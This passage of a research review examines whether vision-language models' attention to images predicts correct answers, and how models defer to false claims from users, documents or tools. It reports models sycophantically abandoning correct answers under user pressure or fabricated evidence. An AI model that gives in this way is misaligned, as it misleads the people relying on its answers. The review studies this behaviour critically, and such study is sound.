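The attention results could be specific to documents. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, kept a false claim fixed and changed only who made it. Their study can show how far deference carries over from documents to users, but its questions were text-only, so it can't show how attention to an image changes.

One study tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on exam questions that each model had answered correctly, adding one sentence that endorsed a wrong option. The models switched to that option more often when the sentence came from a user than from an unnamed third party, and much more often than either when it came from a textbook, an expert or a lookup tool. When a user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed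 their answer usually sided with the source. Telling a model that the user would never see its reply made little difference, which suggests that the models don't give in mainly to win the user's approval.

By that ordering, a retrieved document might influence a model more than a user making the same unsupported claim. The documents in Basavaraj and Chandel's test are headed only "Retrieved documents", with no claim of reliability, so it is uncertain where they fall between a friend's opinion and a textbook. The rates of 35% to 70% are therefore a poor estimate of how often the same models would accept such a claim from a user.

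Shapira and colleagues also found that deference to users and deference to sources rely on partly overlapping mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they set to zero 1,000 weights that supported deference to users. Llama then yielded on 37.5% of new questions with the same kinds of pressure, down from 57.4%. The edit also weakened the response to reliable sources, which the researchers hadn't used to select the weights. When they selected weights using only claims from reliable sources, about a third matched the original set, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the user-based selection with different examples.

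The effect of adding a false document to a user's argument depends on the model. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested models on 400 yes-or-no questions about medical scans. After a model answered correctly, a user argued for the opposite answer, either in words alone or with a picture of a fabricated prescription attached. When the user simply insisted, the prescription raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned its answer from 45.9% to 89.6%. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the prescription lowered the rate under all three kinds of pressure tested, in one case from 77.7% to 50.9%.

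Ahmed and colleagues suspect that the prescription makes Qwen3-VL-8B re-examine the scan. When the model's first answer was wrong and the user agreed with it, the model switched to the right answer on 47% of items without the prescription and on 70% with it. This resembles the rise in attention that Basavaraj and Chandel measured when a document contradicted the image, but Ahmed and colleagues didn't measure attention. Their user also mentioned the prescription in words, so the test shows the combined effect of the picture and the sentence.

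In the available measurements, pressure from users has the opposite effect on attention. *Stress Tests REVEAL* found that sycophantic prompts lowered the share of attention that instruction-tuned Qwen models gave to the video, most of all in the late layers, where a false document raised Qwen2-VL's attention to the image. The video study measured attention from the words of the reply instead of the last prompt token, and its prompts weren't matched word for word. The rise in visual attention is therefore a finding about documents until someone tests the same false sentence in a user's message and in a document, beside the same image.

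## Whether visual attention predicts correct answers at all

Basavaraj and Chandel found that a model follows a false document more often on items where it gives the image less attention. The share of attention on the image is a useful warning sign only if it reflects whether the model uses the image. Experiments without misleading text can test this. If attention did reflect use, a model should usually answer correctly when it attends to the right part of a picture, and its wrong answers should usually come with attention elsewhere.

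The debate over what attention weights show is older than these models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention Is Not Explanation*, studied small recurrent networks that classify text or answer questions about it. The attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered, and for many inputs Jain and Wallace could substitute very different weights and leave the prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation* that a network learns its attention together with its other parameters, so changing the weights for one example at a time proves little. They instead trained whole networks to use different attention, and could often get nearly the same predictions, but the new weights were less useful than the originals for guiding a simpler model. On some datasets the networks did just as well with equal weight on every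 word, so learned attention could not explain their performance there. They concluded that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one, and that researchers have to test it in each setting.

### Attention on the evidence, and a wrong answer

Liu and colleagues examined where a model's attention falls when it gets an answer wrong. They used questions whose answers appear as text in the picture, such as on a scanned receipt or a sign in a photograph. For each layer, they scored how well its attention picks out the patches that annotators marked as relevant.

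Late layers did this well. After some cleaning of the attention maps, the best layers of six models reached AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.85, averaged over four sets of questions. Layers in the first half of each network reached only 0.51 to 0.73.

The late layers also gave more attention to the evidence than to the rest of the image when the final answer was wrong. Liu and colleagues call this pattern "seeing but not believing". In one example, a model attended to the right region but mentioned a "nano receiver", probably because that phrase often appears near the brand name Logitech in its training text. In other cases the model refused to answer or gave only part of the answer.

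So attention on the right place does not guarantee a right answer. Average attention curves for right and wrong answers don't show how well attention separates the two. If the evidence got slightly less attention on wrong answers, the curves would look much alike, but attention to the evidence would still predict errors to some degree.

A model might also attend to the right patches and still fail because those patches hold too little detail. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this when cropping and enlarging part of a photograph improved answers. Liu and colleagues ran a test that helps separate the two explanations. They made a smooth mask from the attention in the best tenth of a model's layers and used it to darken the parts of the picture that got little attention, to no less than half their brightness. They then asked the question again with the edited picture.

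Darkening the area around the evidence in each image raised exact-match accuracy by an average of 5.67 points across eight models, from about 64% to 70%. Darkening adds no detail to the evidence, so the models must already have had the information they needed for many of the extra correct answers.

The gain is harder to interpret for the four LLaVA and InternVL models, whose mask came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B because extracting their own attention took too much memory. The largest gain, 11.1 points in a 7B LLaVA model, therefore doesn't show whether LLaVA's own attention was on the evidence. The four models that used their own attention gained 4.6 to 6.5 points.

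The edited picture also came with a new instruction to use only words from the picture. This instruction suits questions whose answers are printed there, and could have raised exact-match accuracy by itself. But the edit probably caused much of the improvement, because leaving out the step that smooths the mask lowered the score by about five points in a separate test.

Another cleaning step removed isolated patches with more than ten times the attention of any neighbour. Liu and colleagues think these patches share textures or edges with the real evidence. They could also be visual sinks. The method scored 2.5 points lower without this step, so a cleaned attention map locates the evidence better than a raw one.

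### Altered pictures and remembered answers

A false claim can also come from what a model learned in training. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, edited pictures of familiar things, adding a fifth leg to a dog, a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and an extra row to a chessboard. The prompts asked neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has, and contained no false claims.

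Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3, correctly answered every question about the unedited pictures. On the edited pictures, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar number. They were right 2.12% of the time on animals with an extra leg. GPT-5 and Grok-4, released later in 2025, behaved similarly.

All five models are closed, so the study has no attention figures for them. To test whether the visual information was available, Vo and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier on the output of vision encoders from open models, and it reached 95.26% on the leg-counting task. This doesn't show what the encoders of the five closed models pass on, but it does show that an encoder can register an extra leg, so a wrong count doesn't necessarily mean the encoder missed it.

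Removing the background from the edited pictures raised accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and cut the share of familiar answers from 75.70% to 35.12%. Accuracy rose only about half as much as the share of familiar answers fell, so the models often replaced the remembered number with another wrong one. Vo and colleagues think the background helps a model recognise the subject and so triggers the remembered answer. Removing the background is similar to the darkening that Liu and colleagues used. Both methods improved answers by suppressing the surroundings, without adding detail to the object in question.

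In one variation, the researchers wrote the subject's name on the edited picture, for example "Adidas" above a four-striped logo, and accuracy fell by another two to six points. The name was a correct label, but it suggested the wrong count. Asking the models to double-check, or to rely only on details in the image, improved accuracy only slightly. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues told the models they tested to focus on the most relevant visual evidence, exact-match accuracy always changed by less than one point.

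Among the open Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL models, the larger versions gave the familiar answer about 1.26 times as often as the smaller ones. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern when users pushed a wrong answer.

### Attention to the correct option in visual puzzles

Some evidence links attention to correct answers. *Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of puzzles adapted from intelligence tests, such as mental rotation and paper folding. People averaged about 80%, while the best models stayed below 50%. Each answer option occupies a known region of the picture, so the researchers could measure how much attention it received.

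For each of 200 puzzles, they computed the share of image attention that fell on the correct option while the model wrote out its reasoning, using the last layer and averaging over heads. This share had a point-biserial correlation of 0.34 with answering correctly. (A point-biserial correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient when one of the two variables is yes or no.) The square of 0.34 is about 0.12, so attention to the correct option accounts for about 12% of the variation in correctness.

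The next table gives the average share of attention on single options.

| Model's answer | Compared options | Share of image attention |
|---|---|---|
| Right (87 puzzles) | Correct option / average wrong option | 0.24 / 0.16 |
| Wrong (113 puzzles) | Option the model chose / correct option | 0.18 / 0.17 |

When the model was wrong, the option it chose got practically the same attention as the correct one. This counts against the objection that a model simply attends to whichever option it is about to choose, since the chosen option would then have stood out in wrong answers too. The figures fit better with a model that sometimes singles out the right option and otherwise spreads its attention over several plausible ones.

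Sinha and colleagues then repeated the analysis with relative attention, which compares attention under the actual question with attention under a generic request about the same image. This discounts patches that attract attention regardless of the question. The correlation rose to 0.41. We would expect this kind of improvement if visual sinks add noise to the measurement.

The study also reports that the model was right on 43.5% of all 200 puzzles, but on only 35.7% of the quarter where the correct option got the most attention. If attention to the correct option is positively correlated with accuracy, accuracy in this quarter should normally be above the average, so either one of these numbers is wrong or they describe different sets of puzzles.

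The correlation could also come partly from differences between types of puzzle. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time on six of the eight types and about 16% on the other two, which have more options. When a picture has fewer options, each tends to be larger and attract more attention, and a guess is more likely to be right. This would produce a positive correlation even if attention had no bearing on reasoning. Computing the correlation within each type would remove the problem. The comparison between 0.24 and 0.16 does not have this problem because it compares options in the same picture.

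The researchers describe attention to the correct option as necessary but not sufficient for a correct answer. There is good evidence that it isn't sufficient, since models often failed on puzzles where they attended to the correct option. But a correlation of this size doesn't show that it's necessary, because it leaves room for many right answers with little attention on the correct option.

They also report that when a model's reasoning mentions part of an image, such as "option A", only 18% of its image attention falls on that part. Whether this is poor grounding depends on how much of the image the part covers. If a picture contains a main figure and four options, option A might cover less than 18% of it, and the model would then be attending to it more than chance would predict.

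### Focused and scattered attention

Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, tested the common belief that an attention map sharply focused on one object suggests a reliable answer, while a scattered map suggests confusion. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and averaged attention from the words of the answer over all heads. They then counted the separate clusters among the patches that together hold the top 30% of the attention. They also measured the map's entropy, which is low when a few patches get nearly all the attention and high when it spreads evenly.

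Neither the number of clusters nor the entropy of the attention map predicted correct answers. Over 3,090 questions, their correlations with correctness were 0.001 and −0.012, and the confidence intervals exclude any correlation stronger than about 0.05 in either direction. Attention was neatly focused on the relevant object in 15% of failures and scattered in 22% of correct answers.

These figures pool different kinds of question, which may hide a relationship within each kind. The set contains 1,000 yes-or-no questions about objects, 1,000 counting questions, 1,000 questions about spatial relations and 90 open-ended ones. Attention focused on one place might accompany right answers when the question concerns one chair, but wrong answers when the model has to count seven. Mann and colleagues observe that when the model answered correctly with scattered attention, the question was often about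 a whole scene, such as whether the day is rainy. Opposite relationships for different kinds of question would pull the pooled correlation toward zero.

A stricter analysis used only the heads that contribute most to the answer. In LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, attention in those heads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in correctness. In PaliGemma it accounted for up to 8%, or a correlation of about 0.28. The paper treats this as a failure of attention to predict correctness, but the correlation is not much smaller than the 0.34 that Sinha and colleagues present as a significant link.

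Full attention maps predicted correct answers better than summaries of their shape did. Mann and colleagues trained a small neural network on LLaVA's attention to each of 576 image patches in each of 32 layers. It predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.504 for entropy alone. A simpler classifier that used 11 hand-made features on the pooled questions was right only 52% to 55% of the time. The full maps therefore contain some information about correctness that cluster counts and entropy discard.

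Attention can affect a model's answer without predicting whether the answer is correct. When the researchers masked the 30% of patches that received the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 points in PaliGemma. They conclude that attention helps a model extract information from the image but does not measure how certain the model is. The drop would be more informative if compared with the effect of masking random patches, the kind of control that Kadir and Sonntag used for attention heads.

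### Signals that do better than attention

Mann and colleagues compared attention with three other ways to predict whether an answer is right. The simplest is self-consistency, where the model answers the same question ten times with some randomness and the researchers measure how often the answers agree. This agreement had a correlation of 0.429 with correctness and an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81, depending on the model. When all ten answers agreed, they were right 90.8% of the time. The method takes ten times as much computation as answering once.

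A classifier trained on hidden states seemed to do even better on POPE, the object benchmark, with AUROCs of 0.956 for LLaVA, 0.738 for PaliGemma and 0.971 for Qwen2-VL. But the paper reports the same three values for a second benchmark of 90 open-ended questions, which two separate tests are very unlikely to produce. On two other sets of questions about photographs, the classifier's AUROCs were 0.72 to 0.85, and these figures seem more reliable.

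The model's confidence in its answer varied most between benchmarks. On POPE it barely predicted correct answers, scoring 0.53 to 0.55. On VQA v2, a set of ordinary questions about photographs, it scored 0.892 in both PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL and beat the hidden-state classifier. A signal that works on one benchmark may fail on another, and the attention results probably depend on the benchmark too.

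Self-consistency would also be poor at catching the errors that matter most for deference. The method detects answers the model is unsure of, but a persuasive false sentence can make a model sure of the wrong answer. A model that has learned that dogs have four legs may answer "four" all ten times when the picture shows a dog with five, and a model that repeats a user's false claim may do so just as consistently.

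### Smooth and uneven attention from layer to layer

In *When Looking Is Not Enough*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied the shape of attention differently, by comparing the layers of one model on a single question. They asked whether low total attention on the image marks the layer where a wrong answer becomes established. Like Li, Cheng and colleagues, they used the hidden state at each layer to see which answer that layer favoured.

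In their main example, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly said that a cricket bat was under the batter's body. The wrong answer became the leading candidate in the middle layers, while attention to the image was still high. Total attention to the image was highest at the layer that produced the answer. This contradicts the simple prediction that a model attends least to the image where it goes wrong.

They then measured how unevenly attention is distributed over neighbouring patches, using the discrete Laplacian. In its common form, this is:

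response at a patch = sum of the weights of its four neighbours − 4 × its own weight

energy of the map = square root of the sum of all squared responses

The energy is low for a smooth map and high for a map with sharp peaks. In an invented example, a head gives the image 0.16 of its attention. If all of it falls on one isolated patch, the energy is about 0.72. If it spreads evenly over a block of four by four patches, the energy is about 0.06. The visual attention share is 0.16 for both maps.

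Cao and colleagues tested the measure on questions the model had answered wrongly. The layer with the most attention on the image favoured the correct answer in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 43% for the layer with the lowest energy. They conclude that the error forms where attention is uneven and that the model briefly recovers the correct answer at the smoothest layer.

The comparison has a weakness because it includes only wrong answers. A layer near the output will nearly always agree with the final answer, which in this set is always wrong. If the layer with the most attention tends to lie near the output, as it did in the cricket example, the 7.7% reflects its position more than its attention. The 43% is not clearly a recovery either, because the questions have yes-or-no answers and an undecided layer would favour the right one about half the time. The same figures for questions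 the model answered correctly would help show whether low energy accompanies right answers or only indecision.

Visual sinks could also explain the peaks. Energy rises most when an isolated patch receives a great deal of attention, and LLaVA-1.5 has irrelevant patches of this kind. The layer with the highest energy may often be the one where visual sinks are strongest. Energy also grows with total attention, since doubling every weight doubles it, so the measure doesn't separate how attention is distributed from how much there is.

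### Amount, location and shape on one scale

The table compares the measures as AUROCs. The figure for *Mind's Eye* is converted from its correlations of 0.34 and 0.41, assuming that attention is normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers.

| What the score uses | What it separates | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Amount: share of attention on the image (Basavaraj and Chandel) | Following the image or a false document | 0.69–0.77 |
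| Location: attention on the correct option (Sinha and colleagues) | Right or wrong answers to puzzles | about 0.70–0.74 |
| Shape: clusters or entropy (Mann and colleagues) | Right or wrong answers | 0.50 |
| Full attention maps, with a trained classifier (Mann and colleagues) | Right or wrong answers | 0.73 |
| Agreement among ten answers (Mann and colleagues) | Right or wrong answers | 0.78–0.81 |

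The first row is narrower than the others because it covers only prompts in which a document contradicts the image. On truthful prompts, Wu and colleagues found a reverse relationship in LLaVA-1.5, which depended most on the image for questions where image tokens received the least attention relative to text.

Where a model attends in an image predicts whether its answer is correct, at least on puzzles where each answer has its own region. It does so about as well as the amount of attention to the image predicts whether the model defers to the text. But models often attend to the right region even when they answer incorrectly, so attention to the right region is a weaker reason to trust an answer than attention elsewhere is to doubt it.

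Simple descriptions of the attention maps' shape do not predict correct answers across mixed questions. The trained classifier does better, but it may have learned to recognise the kinds of question LLaVA tends to get right or wrong from the patterns they leave in the maps. A second classifier given only the wording of each question would show how much of the 0.73 depends on attention.
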